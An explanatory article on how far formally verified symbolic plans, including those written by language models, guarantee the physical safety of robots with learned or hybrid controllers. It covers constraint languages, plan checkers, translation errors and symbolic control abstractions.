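# Can planning with formal safety constraints guarantee the safety of learned and hybrid controllers?

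## What the guarantee would have to say

In a cyber-physical system, such as a robot, an aircraft or a power grid, software senses and acts on a physical process. Many of these systems decide what to do using a planner, a program that searches for a symbolic plan. A symbolic plan is a sequence of named actions ("fetch the crate", "wait at the line") that leads from a start state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. Engineers can give the planner a safety constraint, a formal statement of what must never happen during a run or what must happen before something else. A checking program can then prove that no step of the plan breaks the constraint.

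The machine that carries out the plan is harder to reason about. It moves continuously, while the plan proceeds in steps. It is usually a hybrid system, which means that its state changes continuously within a mode, such as driving, and jumps when it switches to another, such as braking. The controller, the rule that turns measured or estimated states into commands to motors and brakes, is now often a learned component. This is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from code that someone could read to find out what it will do. The question is how much of a proof about the plan still holds for such a machine.

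*SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to write plans for robots, states that "safety can be guaranteed" once the model runs inside an assurance framework called SafePilot. This is true of the plan, because SafePilot returns rejected plans to the model for repair and lets through only those that pass every check. How much of the robot's behavior the guarantee covers depends on the controllers and hardware that carry out the plan.

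### The layers beneath a plan

Roboticists usually divide the work into layers. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a decision-making layer that takes input from perception and works with discrete symbols, a layer below it that computes trajectories from a simplified model of the robot, and a bottom layer of real-time feedback control that drives the actuators. In a warehouse robot, the task planner produces "wait at the line". The motion planner turns this into a trajectory, which gives a position and speed for each moment of the approach. The controller compares the trajectory with the robot's estimated position many times a second and adjusts the motor and brakes. Perception supplies that estimate from cameras and other sensors. The final part is the physical machine, with its tyres, its load and the floor it runs on. Self-driving cars have a similar stack with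 more layers. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) puts a route planner at the top and, beneath it, a layer that switches between situations such as changing lanes and crossing an intersection.

The upper layers leave out detail because planning would otherwise be intractable. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) gives an example in which the top layer divides the floor into polygonal cells and deals only with the order in which the robot visits them, not with speed or clock time. The middle layer plans in continuous space with a simple linear model, and the full nonlinear dynamics appear only below that.

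A proof about a symbolic plan therefore covers the output of the task planner but not the layers below it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) state in *SafeInferCom* that a plan that passes their checker is valid relative to the supplied task description, and that the result does not extend to errors in that description, to perception or to physical execution. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, that a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact with the objects the robot handles.

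*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a desktop robot arm stacked blocks according to plans from two versions of a small language model, with 30 trials for each version. The checker accepted 17 plans from one version and 19 from the other, and the arm executed only those plans. It completed 13 and 14 of them. In the other nine cases, a quarter of the accepted plans, the arm placed a block too imprecisely or the stack grew beyond its reach. The experiment used one arm, one workspace and a fixed set of movements, so this failure rate can't be generalized to other systems. None of the failures broke an encoded constraint, but they show that the proof depends on each action having its intended effect. The checker assumes that block A is on block B after "put A on B". If block A is on the table instead, the rest of the plan starts from a state that the checker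 did not cover.

### A robot, an aisle and a line

Suppose a warehouse robot drives down a straight aisle towards a pedestrian crossing. It must not cross a line on the floor before the crossing. Its plan is correct: drive up to the line and wait there. The robot accelerates at no more than 1 m/s². Its designers assume that it brakes at no less than 2 m/s². Its controller issues a new command every 0.1 s, and its position estimate is never off by more than 0.05 m.

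These four numbers fix how much room the robot needs. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved, with the help of a theorem prover, a rule for when a robot may accelerate. For an obstacle that stands still, the measured distance d to it must satisfy

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) + Δ

where v is the present speed, A the greatest acceleration, b the weakest braking, ε the longest time between commands and Δ the position error. The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its present speed. The second covers the worst moment to be late, when the robot has just started to accelerate and the next command is a full 0.1 s away: it covers ground in that time, and it then has a higher speed to brake from. At 2 m/s the three terms come to 1.00, 0.31 and 0.05 m, or 1.36 m in all. A controller that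 accelerates only when it has more room than this, and otherwise brakes, keeps the robot behind the line, provided that the robot had room to brake when it started.

### Every start, every disturbance, every run

That last sentence is nearly a guarantee, but it leaves some of its conditions unstated. Written in full, a guarantee is that the constraint holds throughout every run of a stated model, for every starting state in a given set and every disturbance within a given bound. A disturbance is any deviation from what the model predicts. In the aisle, the starting states are those with enough room to brake. The disturbance bound allows any position error up to 0.05 m and any braking rate of at least 2 m/s². The model consists of the equations of motion and the controller's rule, and the constraint is that the robot stays short of the line.

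Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes the same statement as φ → [α]ψ. φ describes the permitted starting states, α is a program that mixes control decisions with differential equations, the square brackets mean "after all runs of", and ψ is the safety condition. Unknown disturbances enter α as free choices, and the proof must hold for every choice. No algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so people usually supply part of the proof. The form of the statement does not depend on where the controller came from. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) states its problem in terms of an initial set, a disturbance set, a safe set and a goal set, and does not assume that the planner's trajectories are safe or even physically possible.

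The sets are the first thing to check in a guarantee, because a true claim can cover very little. A proof for speeds up to 2 m/s does not apply at 3 m/s, where the same robot needs 2.76 m. The sets ought to contain the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, loads, weather and other circumstances for which the builder claims safety. The guarantee also depends on the stated model, and mathematics cannot prove that this condition holds. Formal verification finds the faults in a model or shows that there are none, as Mitsch and colleagues put it, but it cannot show whether the model is realistic.

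Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest kind covers the worst case: "From any permitted start, with any position error up to 0.05 m and any braking rate of at least 2 m/s², the robot never crosses the line." A probabilistic guarantee replaces some of the bounds with a known distribution: "If braking rates vary from one approach to the next according to this distribution, the robot crosses the line in at most one approach in a million." A statistical guarantee uses samples instead of a known distribution: "In 3,000 approaches drawn at random from the operating conditions, the robot never crossed the line, so with 95% confidence it crosses in fewer than one approach in a thousand under those conditions." Kim and colleagues classify both probabilistic and statistical guarantees as statistical evidence. They are better kept separate, because a probabilistic guarantee fails when the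 distribution is wrong, while a statistical one fails when the samples don't represent the conditions in which the robot operates. Good benchmark results without a bound on the probability of failure are evidence, but not a guarantee.

Fulton and Platzer argue for worst-case guarantees where probabilistic ones are not enough. A disturbance that is unlikely on any one approach can become very likely over many. If it has a 5% chance of occurring on each approach, independently of the others, the chance that it occurs at least once in a hundred approaches is above 99%. But a worst-case proof needs a bound that holds, and for some parts of the machine, especially cameras, nobody may have one.

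None of these statements guarantees that the robot will do its job, since a robot that never leaves its charging bay never crosses the line. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charger. If it has no other objective, its best course is to stay there permanently. Safety concerns all runs, whereas task completion requires at least that some run reaches the goal, and the two need separate proofs. Xu and colleagues' checker in *SafeInferCom* accordingly sorts plans into unsafe, safe but short of the goal, and valid. A stationary robot is also not safe in every sense. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish a robot that is at rest whenever a collision occurs from one that also leaves others enough room to stop. A robot parked just round a blind corner could meet the first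 standard but fail the second.

### How a correct plan could still end in a crossing

The plan "wait at the line" can pass every check and the robot can still roll over the line, for at least six reasons.

The constraint may be wrong. If it keeps only the robot's centre behind a line, and the bumper sits 0.4 m further forward, the robot can satisfy it and still stop with its bumper over the line. The checker has no access to the author's intent, so somebody has to examine the constraint itself.

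The plan may also contain an impossible step. A robot moving at 2 m/s, 0.6 m from the line, cannot "wait at the line" because braking alone takes a metre. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) traces such steps to planners that have no explicit contract with the controllers below them, so the controllers must reject or repair the steps. *From Kinematics to Dynamics* (2026) treats the repair as a learning problem. The alternative is to plan on a discrete model that contains only steps that the robot's real dynamics allow.

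A missed mode switch is easier to overlook. In the model, the robot changes from driving to braking exactly where it should, but in the aisle it changes at the next command, up to 0.1 s later. At a steady 2 m/s, it therefore stops up to 0.2 m further on. To catch this, a check has to follow the motion between the steps of the plan and through each switch.

Even a perfect check of the model can't guarantee safety if the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes. Suppose dust on the floor cuts the braking rate to 1.5 m/s². A robot that starts to accelerate at 2 m/s with 1.36 m to go, as the rule permits, now needs 1.68 m to stop and ends about 0.3 m over the line. Somebody must therefore measure how far the machine departs from the model and include the difference in the disturbance bound.

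A neural network controller may drive well throughout its training and still accelerate at some rare combination of speed and distance where it should brake. As *CSymPlan* (2026) points out, performance in training gives a learned controller no formal guarantee. Even when the planned path is free of collisions, the robot can collide with something if it tracks the path badly. The builder has to verify the network together with the physics it acts on, or put a safeguard between the network and the brakes.

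Finally, the camera may misread the scene. If glare shifts its estimate of the line by half a metre, ten times the error that the proof allows, every later calculation will be correct but for the wrong position. Platzer regards this as the hardest part, because logic can remove safety-relevant control errors only if sensing errors stay within bounds, and someone has to justify those bounds. According to Fulton and Platzer, even formally defining correct behaviour for perception was still an open problem in 2018. Where no bound can be established, safety can only be assessed from samples.

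### Five answers

Researchers give five main answers to whether planning with formal constraints can make a learned or hybrid controller safe. The first is to build the controller from a sound abstraction, a simpler and usually finite model that includes everything the real system can do, so that whatever they prove about the model also holds for the system. *CSymPlan* takes this approach to certified planning and control for robot arms with many joints. The second is to accept a learned controller and prove that the closed loop, the controller and the physical system acting on each other, stays safe, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* aims to do. The third, which Fulton and Platzer prefer, is to guard the learned part at run time with a monitor that allows only actions proved safe, so that the network itself needs no proof. The fourth is to accept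 statistical guarantees, and Manganaris and colleagues expect verification to reach large networks and unstructured environments by weakening its guarantees. The fifth, which also appears in the debate about Guaranteed Safe AI (a proposal to prove AI systems safe against an explicit model of the world), is that the danger lies mostly in the differences between the model and the world, and a proof about the model can show little about those differences.

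## Writing the safety constraint and checking a plan against it

All five answers need a constraint that a program can evaluate. Engineers write constraints in formal languages because an instruction such as "Keep clear of the crossing" leaves open what counts as clear and when the rule applies. The three main languages differ in what a formula can refer to: facts in a planner's state, the order of named events, or measured quantities such as metres and seconds.

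### Three constraint languages

Most symbolic planners read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One PDDL file lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and a second lists the objects, the start state and the goal. PDDL3, an extended version, adds constraints on the whole run. The rule about the line in the warehouse becomes

`(always (not (past-line robot)))`

which requires `past-line` to be false in every state that the plan produces. Another construct, `sometime-before`, fixes an order. If the robot may cross after a supervisor has released it, the constraint is

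`(sometime-before (past-line robot) (released robot))`

The later event comes first in the formula, so an author can easily reverse the two. The construct is also weaker than it looks, because one release satisfies it for the rest of the run. A robot that a supervisor released in the morning could cross all day.

The advantage of PDDL3 is that the constraint uses the same vocabulary as the actions, so a planner can search for a plan that respects it. But PDDL3 offers a fixed set of patterns. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets an author nest a few operators freely. Its formulas are about propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. Manganaris and colleagues list four temporal operators: X (at the next step), F (at some step from now on), G (at every step from now on) and U (until). If `cross` is true at any step in which the robot crosses the line, the basic rule is G ¬cross,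 where ¬ means "not". A rule that applies afresh each time a signal turns red is

G (red → (¬cross U green))

A formula might require that whenever the signal is red, the robot must not cross until the signal turns green. "Until" also requires the signal to turn green eventually, so if it gets stuck on red, a robot that waits at the line forever violates the formula even though it endangers nobody. An author who cares only about safety needs a weaker "until" without that requirement.

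Tools can turn any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and tracks what the formula still requires. Engineers can use the automaton to check a plan, build a controller or monitor a robot as it works. But LTL describes time in steps rather than seconds, and it has no measure of distance.

Signal temporal logic (STL) supplies both. Each proposition compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and each temporal operator carries a time interval. Let d be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the line, negative once the bumper is over it. For an approach that lasts a minute, the rule is

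G[0,60] (d ≥ 0)

An STL formula also has a robustness value, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates it. Here the value is the smallest d during the minute. It is +0.3 for a robot that stops 0.3 m short of the line and −0.3 for the robot that slid 0.3 m over it on a dusty floor. In longer formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger, while G takes the lowest margin in its interval and F takes the highest. The margin matters when measurements are inexact. The robot's position estimate may be off by up to 0.05 m, so a measured robustness of 0.06 shows that the robot stayed behind the line, but 0.02 does not.

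STL suits controllers and recorded runs, and it requires the author to name a measurable quantity for every proposition. A symbolic plan contains no distances or speeds, so a plan checker cannot apply STL to it unless someone first simulates the motion. Checkers for symbolic plans therefore mostly use PDDL3 or LTL.

### What an accepted plan proves

Suppose the robot must carry a crate from a storage bay over the crossing to a packing station, and must not cross before its release. The plan has five actions: fetch the crate, drive to the line, wait for the release, cross, and put the crate down.

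The checker first confirms that it can parse the plan and that every action and object exists in the task description. It then tests whether the first action's preconditions hold in the start state, s₀. For example, fetching a crate requires the robot and the crate to be in the same place. If they are, the checker applies the effect ("the robot holds the crate") to get the next state, s₁. It repeats this for each action until it has the whole sequence from s₀ to s₅, then evaluates the constraint on the sequence and the goal on s₅. Xu and colleagues' verifier in *SLoSa* follows this order, and the first failed check determines the verdict.

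If the planner leaves out the wait, every action is still possible and the crate still arrives, but the checker rejects the plan because the robot is past the line in s₃ without an earlier release. If the planner leaves out the fetch instead, "put the crate down" fails because the robot holds nothing, and the checker never tests the constraint.

An accepted plan is guaranteed to produce a sequence of states that satisfies the constraint and ends in a goal state, provided that the start state matches the description and every action has exactly its listed effects. This guarantee has the same form as the one in the previous section, but with a single starting state and no disturbances. It also covers only the states before and after each action. "Drive to the line" is modeled as one jump from s₁ to s₂, so the guarantee does not cover the positions the robot passes on the way.

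### Searching for a safe plan or checking a proposed one

A classical planner such as OPTIC searches through possible action sequences for one that reaches the goal without breaking a PDDL3 constraint. If it exhausts every possibility without finding a plan, then no safe plan exists. However, the search can take a long time. *SafeGen-LLM* reports a test of OPTIC on 48 problems in each of two standard domains, with a five-minute limit per problem. OPTIC solved 46% of the block-stacking problems and 65% of the problems in which robots with two grippers carry objects between rooms. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, solved all 96 in about 100 seconds each.

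A language model, however, can write a plan without working out the state after each action, so a fluent plan can contain an impossible or forbidden step. The guarantee has to come from a separate verifier whose result depends only on the plan and the task description. Once the verifier accepts a plan, the proof holds whether the plan came from a classical planner, a language model or a random generator. SafeGen-LLM also checked plans from a classical planner, OPTIC, with the plan validator VAL before using them as training data.

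A better model gives the robot a plan more often, but the accepted plans carry the same guarantee. Without extra training, the language model Qwen3-14B, combined with SafePilot's repair loop, produced an acceptable plan for 25% of the tasks and needed 4.1 attempts on average. After training on verified plans and the verifier's verdicts, it succeeded on 97.5% of the tasks with an average of 1.2 attempts.

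Xu and colleagues describe two other systems that use LTL. The Safety Chip enforces LTL constraints on an agent driven by a language model, while SELP translates a user's words into well-formed temporal logic formulas for a motion planner. The Safety Chip's protection depends on its formulas and the module that enforces them, whatever actions the model proposes. In SELP, a language model writes the formula, and a verifier cannot detect when a well-formed formula expresses the wrong rule.

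### Why most rejected plans contain impossible steps

*SLoSa* aims to get acceptable plans from models small enough to run on a robot. Xu and colleagues used four domains: block stacking, the two-gripper robots, a car ferry, and a worker who collects spanners and tightens nuts. For each problem, they found a plan with a classical planner and added a constraint that this plan broke, so that a model could not succeed by ignoring the constraint. They kept the problem only if some other plan satisfied the constraint. They trained three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, first on verified plans and then by reinforcement learning. The verifier's verdict set the reward in the second stage: −1 for unreadable output, −0.9 to −0.7 for an impossible action, −0.6 to −0.4 for a broken constraint, −0.3 to −0.1 for a missed goal, and 1 for success.

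The table gives the outcomes on 200 test problems, before any repair, as percentages.

| Planner | Success | Missed goal | Broken constraint | Impossible action | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 26.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 31.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, trained | 74.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
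| Qwen3-14B, trained | 76.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0.5 |

The three small models solved none of the problems before training. The comparison with the two large models is less informative, because every model had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse here than the older GPT-5.2 did on SafeGen-LLM's problems, although the problems also differed.

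The table lists almost no broken constraints, but the models may have proposed unsafe plans more often than this suggests. The verifier tests the constraint only on plans whose actions are all possible, so a plan that contains an impossible action and would also have broken the constraint counts only as impossible. Plans also have more chances to fail on preconditions, because every action has them, whereas a constraint may concern only the order of two events.

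In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B on the same number of plans, but for problems without constraints. The model then produced an executable plan that reached the goal in 17.5% of the tests, and 80% of those plans broke the constraint. When the training plans came from problems in which the constraint mattered, it reached the goal in 59.5% of the tests, and only 0.8% of those plans broke the constraint. So the training did teach the model to respect constraints, but the evidence for this is the share of unsafe plans among those that work, which the small numbers in the "broken constraint" column can hide.

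If a robot runs only accepted plans, the reason a plan is rejected affects the robot's usefulness but not its safety. With up to three rounds of planning and repair in SafePilot, the trained Llama-8B found an acceptable plan for 77.5% of the problems. For the rest, the robot would have had no plan to run.

In the team's trials on a desktop robot arm, 9 of the 36 accepted plans failed physically, though none broke an encoded constraint. With so few trials, the true failure rate for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 41%. Symbolic constraints can still help prevent collisions. In SafeGen-LLM's own demonstration on a similar arm, a plan that broke an ordering constraint made blocks collide, while the plan that satisfied it did not.

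In the SLoSa trials, a vision-language model wrote the PDDL3 problem from photographs of the blocks and a description of the constraints. The verifier checked each plan against that problem. If the model had mistaken one block for another or misread a constraint, the verifier would have accepted any plan that satisfied the incorrect problem.

### When the constraint itself is wrong

The simplest error is to leave out a hazard. The warehouse constraint covers the line and the release, but not the forklift that backs out of a side aisle, so a plan that sends the robot into the forklift's path passes every check. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints do not capture every real hazard. They chose each constraint because it ruled out a particular plan. This is a good way to train a model, but it does not show that the list of hazards is complete. Some researchers mine constraints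 from data to find rules that an author forgot, but this only helps with hazards that appear in the data.

Mistranslation is a second source of error. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents into LTL five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right on 83% of its attempts, and the worst, GPT-5-mini, on 63%. The most common fault, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true while the requirement was broken. This is the most dangerous kind of error because a checker would then approve an unsafe plan.

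One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the attempts got it right. Many had the implication the wrong way round. The equivalent for the warehouse is "the robot may pass except when a pedestrian is on the crossing". A model that makes this mistake writes

G (¬pedestrian → may_pass)

when the rule should be

G (pedestrian → ¬may_pass)

An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. When a pedestrian is on the crossing, the left side of the first formula is false, so the formula is true whatever the robot does.

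Larger tests give lower success rates. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas, described each in English in four ways and used a program to check whether a model's translation was logically equivalent to the original. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right and GPT-5.5 got 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and many were more complex than anything a safety engineer would write, so these rates may understate accuracy on simple rules. But on instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions, where the model also had to work out what the propositions referred to, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right.

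Automatic checks of the formula's form do little to catch such errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose output was well-formed in 93.7% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 27.8%. In 86.2% of cases, the formula also passed checks that it could be satisfied and was not trivial, so roughly two thirds of the formulas that passed every check were still wrong. In *LTLGuard* (2026), adding syntax rules and examples raised the share of syntactically valid formulas produced by a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% were correct.

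Much of the difficulty in translating a constraint into logic is tying each proposition to the right object, since a formula with the correct structure can still refer to the wrong aisle. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right in every warehouse test, but only 38.8% of its formulas were correct when the objects also had to be right. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports 46.2% accuracy for the best of three complete translation systems in its warehouse domain and attributes the low score to the same step.

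Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammar rules to turn each formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it before their software builds a controller. Among the correctly translated robot instructions that the software could handle, it found a controller for 97.3%, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. The researchers have not yet measured how often users notice a wrong formula, and a user could easily confirm one that reads "if no pedestrian is on the crossing, the robot may pass."

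A correct formula can also refer to something that nobody measures. In a plan checker, the start state or an action's effect makes `crossing-clear` true. On the robot, someone has to define it in terms of camera images or a light barrier, with a threshold and an error bound. If no sensor can supply the value, engineers can prove that the plan satisfies the formula but can't tell whether the moving robot does. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 29 badly formed propositions. Some bundled several conditions into one, and some models defined a condition and its opposite as separate propositions. If `clear` and `occupied` were unrelated facts, a checker would accept a state in which the crossing is both.

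### Checking one plan in many environments

Even with a correct constraint, a plan checker covers one start state in one environment. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, widen this for drone missions. They fix the rules that a drone follows on a three-dimensional grid, including how it avoids obstacles, and leave the environment open. The positions and sizes of up to four obstacles and four no-fly zones are unknowns within stated ranges. The check uses Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. Writing θ for an environment and X for a run, the question is

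∃θ ∃X: Run(X, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X, θ)

or, in words, whether any permitted environment allows a run that breaks the mission requirement Φ. That requirement includes both safety and a landing at the destination within a fixed number of steps. If Z3 finds a solution, the engineer gets a concrete counterexample with the layout and the flight path. If Z3 shows that there is none, the mission succeeds in every layout within the ranges. With the ranges for its low-risk region, two obstacles and two no-fly zones allow more than 10¹⁶ layouts, far too many to test one at a time.

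When the researchers kept obstacles away from the drone's usual route, Z3 ruled out a violation in almost all of about 71,000 queries, with a few timeouts. (One row of the results lists one more outcome than it has queries.) When they put obstacles near the route, Z3 found a violation in every one of the more than 10,000 queries in the reported totals. The slowest query took 16 seconds. The results show that the method is fast, but the safe cases were easy. In the one safe case that the researchers explain, the drone never flew beyond grid coordinate 28 in one direction and every obstacle began at 38 or further, so comparing those coordinates is enough to rule out a violation. The method would be more useful where obstacles overlap the route and the drone usually, but not always, avoids them.

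The proof also holds only for the model, in which obstacles do not move, the drone has no speed, and every step uses the same amount of battery in any direction. Ul Ain and colleagues test safety only at grid positions and do not model the space the drone passes through between them. A real drone has width and may overshoot a turn, so it could hit a wall in a layout that the solver had found safe. Similarly, a solver could check the warehouse robot's plan for every position of the line and every moment of release, but the plan treats "drive to the line" as a single step, so the solver would not separately check the last 1.36 m, in which the robot has to brake.

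## Building a discrete model whose plans the real dynamics can follow

A step of a correct plan can fail on a moving robot in two ways. First, the step may be impossible. For example, a robot told to wait at a line may already be too close to brake in time. The planner cannot detect this if its model records which patch of floor the robot is on but not its speed. Second, the step may be possible but unsafe. If two free patches of floor meet at a corner where a rack stands, a robot that drives diagonally from one to the other will hit the rack.

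Engineers can avoid both errors by deriving the discrete model from the equations of motion instead of writing it by hand. They divide the machine's states, such as its positions and speeds, into cells. For each cell and each command, they compute a set that contains every state the machine could be in at the next time step, and they list all the cells this set touches. A program then searches the finite model for a policy, a table with a suitable command for each cell. While the machine runs, software measures the state at every time step, finds its cell and issues the command from the table. Control engineers call this symbolic control. Its symbols are cells, whereas a symbol in a task plan stands for a fact such as "the robot holds the crate".

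### The aisle in half-metre cells

Take a simplified aisle in which the robot moves a short distance in each time step and comes to rest again:

x⁺ = x + u + w

Here x is the robot's position in metres, x⁺ is its position one step later, and u is the command, which can be −0.5 ("back"), 0 ("stay") or 0.5 ("forward"). The disturbance w can be any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The line is at 10 m. Cell k runs from 0.5k up to 0.5(k + 1), so cell 19 is the last one before the line and cell 20 is forbidden.

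A robot in cell 10 is somewhere between 5.0 and 5.5 m. "Forward" takes it to somewhere between 5.4 and 6.1 m, which may be in cell 10, 11 or 12. The same calculation for every command gives the whole model:

| Command | Cells the robot may be in after a step from cell k |
|---|---|
| back | k − 2, k − 1, k |
| stay | k − 1, k, k + 1 |
| forward | k, k + 1, k + 2 |

To find a safe policy, a program starts with all the cells short of the line. It deletes any cell from which every command could lead out of the remaining cells, and repeats this until nothing changes. From cell 19, "forward" and "stay" can both end in cell 20, so the robot has to go back. From cell 18 it may stay or go back, and from cell 17 or below it may also go forward. (A wall at the other end of the aisle would need the same rules in mirror image.) Every cell therefore has a safe command, so the program deletes none of them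 and the robot can stay safe from any cell short of the line.

A fixed plan does worse. Suppose the robot starts at 4.5 m and the plan is ten forward steps, which should take it to 9.5 m. Disturbances can shift it by up to 1 m in total in either direction, so it ends between 8.5 and 10.5 m, at worst half a metre over the line. A checker that counts each step as exactly 0.5 m would accept this plan. The policy chooses each command from the robot's current cell, so the errors do not accumulate in the same way, and from the same start the robot never passes 9.6 m.

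### Two conditions that carry the proof over

The policy is safe on the cells. For it to be safe on the floor as well, the model and the machine must be related in the right way. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, define such a relation. Write F₁(x, u) for the set of states that the machine can reach from state x in one step under command u, and U₁(x) for the commands it can execute in x. F₂(q, u) and U₂(q) are the corresponding sets for a cell q of the finite model. Q(x) is the set of cells that contain x, and every state must lie in at least one. Q is a feedback refinement relation if two conditions hold for every state x and every cell q in Q(x):

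1. U₂(q) ⊆ U₁(x)
2. Q(F₁(x, u)) ⊆ F₂(q, u) for every command u in U₂(q)

The first condition means that the machine can execute every command the model allows in a cell from anywhere in that cell. The second means that the model's listed successors include every cell the machine could end up in, and they may include others. If speed is part of the state, "brake" is still available at 2 m/s and 0.6 m from the line, but the second condition requires the model to list cells beyond the line among the successors.

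The proof that safety carries over works step by step. When the machine is in some state x, software finds a cell q that contains x, and the policy picks a command from U₂(q). The machine can execute that command by the first condition, and its next cell is one that the model lists by the second. Repeating the argument shows that any run of the machine, written as a sequence of cells, is also a run of the model under the same policy. So if the policy keeps every run of the model out of forbidden cells, it keeps the machine out of them too.

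Whoever writes the constraint also has to translate it into cells cautiously. A cell is forbidden if any part of it touches the forbidden region, and it counts as a goal cell only if it lies entirely inside the goal. With this translation, the theorem of Reissig and colleagues covers any requirement on single runs, including any formula in linear temporal logic.

The model must also account for errors in the measured position. The robot's estimate may be off by 0.05 m, so near a boundary the software may look up the neighbouring cell. The remedy is to widen each cell by 0.05 m on both sides, so that cells overlap, and to require a command that is safe for every cell the software might look up. In the aisle, the table of successors stays the same, but the widened cell 19 now reaches 10.05 m and becomes forbidden. Every rule therefore moves back by one cell, and the robot must turn round half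 a metre earlier. Adding the measurement error to the disturbance w is not enough. In an example from Reissig and colleagues, a sensor can confuse two states that need different commands. The controller always reaches its goal in a model that treats the sensor error as a disturbance, but on the machine the sensor can report the wrong state at every step, so the controller repeats the wrong command forever.

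### Is the relation necessary?

Both conditions are necessary only for a model that is meant to work with every controller. Reissig and colleagues prove that they must hold if every controller designed for the model, once connected to the machine through the cell lookup, is to produce only runs that the model contains. The aisle example shows why the second condition is needed. If the machine can jump from cell 17 to cell 19 under "forward" and the model omits this, then a controller that goes forward in cell 17 satisfies "never jump from 17 to 19" in the model but can violate it on the floor. A particular controller may still be safe when the model is unsound, for instance because it never uses the command in question, but the model no longer gives a reason to believe that it is safe.

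Approximate bisimulation is an older way to relate a machine to a finite model. It requires that each system can match every step of the other, with outputs that never differ by more than a stated amount. Because the match runs in both directions, showing that no policy exists for the model can also show that none exists for the machine, once the constraint allows for the mismatch. A feedback refinement relation cannot show this. But a bisimulation only requires that some matching step exists, which makes the controller harder to use. In one example from Reissig and colleagues, two states of the machine share a cell but need different commands, so a controller given only the cell cannot select the right one. In another, a controller that needs no memory on the model needs some on the machine. In practice, such a controller contains a running copy of the model, which can have millions of states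 and billions of transitions.

Researchers in hierarchical planning use a different condition, the downward refinement property. An abstraction has this property if every plan that solves the abstract problem can be filled in with detailed steps to solve the full problem, so the planner never has to go back and choose another abstract plan. But the property only ensures that a detailed plan exists. The planner still has to find it, and if that plan is a fixed sequence, disturbances can push the machine off it, as they did in the aisle. With a feedback refinement relation, the planner has no steps to fill in because the machine executes the command in the table directly, and the relation covers every outcome of that command.

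### What a finite model costs

Computing the successors of one cell is cheap. Reissig and colleagues simulate a single run from the centre of the cell and draw a box around its end point that is large enough for every other start in the cell and every disturbance. The half-width of the box is

β(r, u) = e^{L(u)τ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{L(u)s} w ds

where r is the half-width of the cell, τ the length of a time step and w the disturbance bound per unit of time, which has to come from evidence about the machine. L(u) is a matrix that limits how fast neighbouring runs can move apart under command u. In the aisle they do not move apart at all, so L is zero and, with a time step of one unit, the half-width is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 m. From the centre of cell 10, "forward" leads to 5.75 m, and the box runs from 5.4 to 6.1 m, as before.

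The main difficulty is the number of cells. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle must patrol between two regions of a maze forever without hitting a wall. Its state has two dimensions for position and one for heading. The model had about 91,000 cells, 49 commands and 37 million transitions. A laptop-class processor built it in 2.25 seconds and found a policy in another 0.54 seconds. The other example is an airliner's landing approach, whose three dimensions are speed, flight-path angle and altitude. With 210 cells per dimension and disturbances in thrust and angle of attack, this model had about 9.4 billion transitions and took 674 seconds to build.

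The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 200 cells per dimension, a three-dimensional grid has 8 million cells and a six-dimensional grid has 6.4 × 10¹³. Storing one byte per cell in six dimensions would take 64 terabytes, not including the transitions between cells.

Larger cells save memory, but they can make a solvable task look impossible. Suppose the robot in the aisle has to get within a metre of the line, which means reaching cell 18 or 19. To find a policy, a program starts with these goal cells and works backwards, adding any cell that has a command whose every outcome is already in the set. It tries cell 17 first, but "forward" from cell 17 can end in cell 17 again, which is not yet in the set. The program therefore stops and reports that no policy exists. The real robot advances at least 0.4 m with every forward command, so it can end in the same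 cell once but not twice in a row. The endless loop exists only in the model, and engineers call such transitions spurious.

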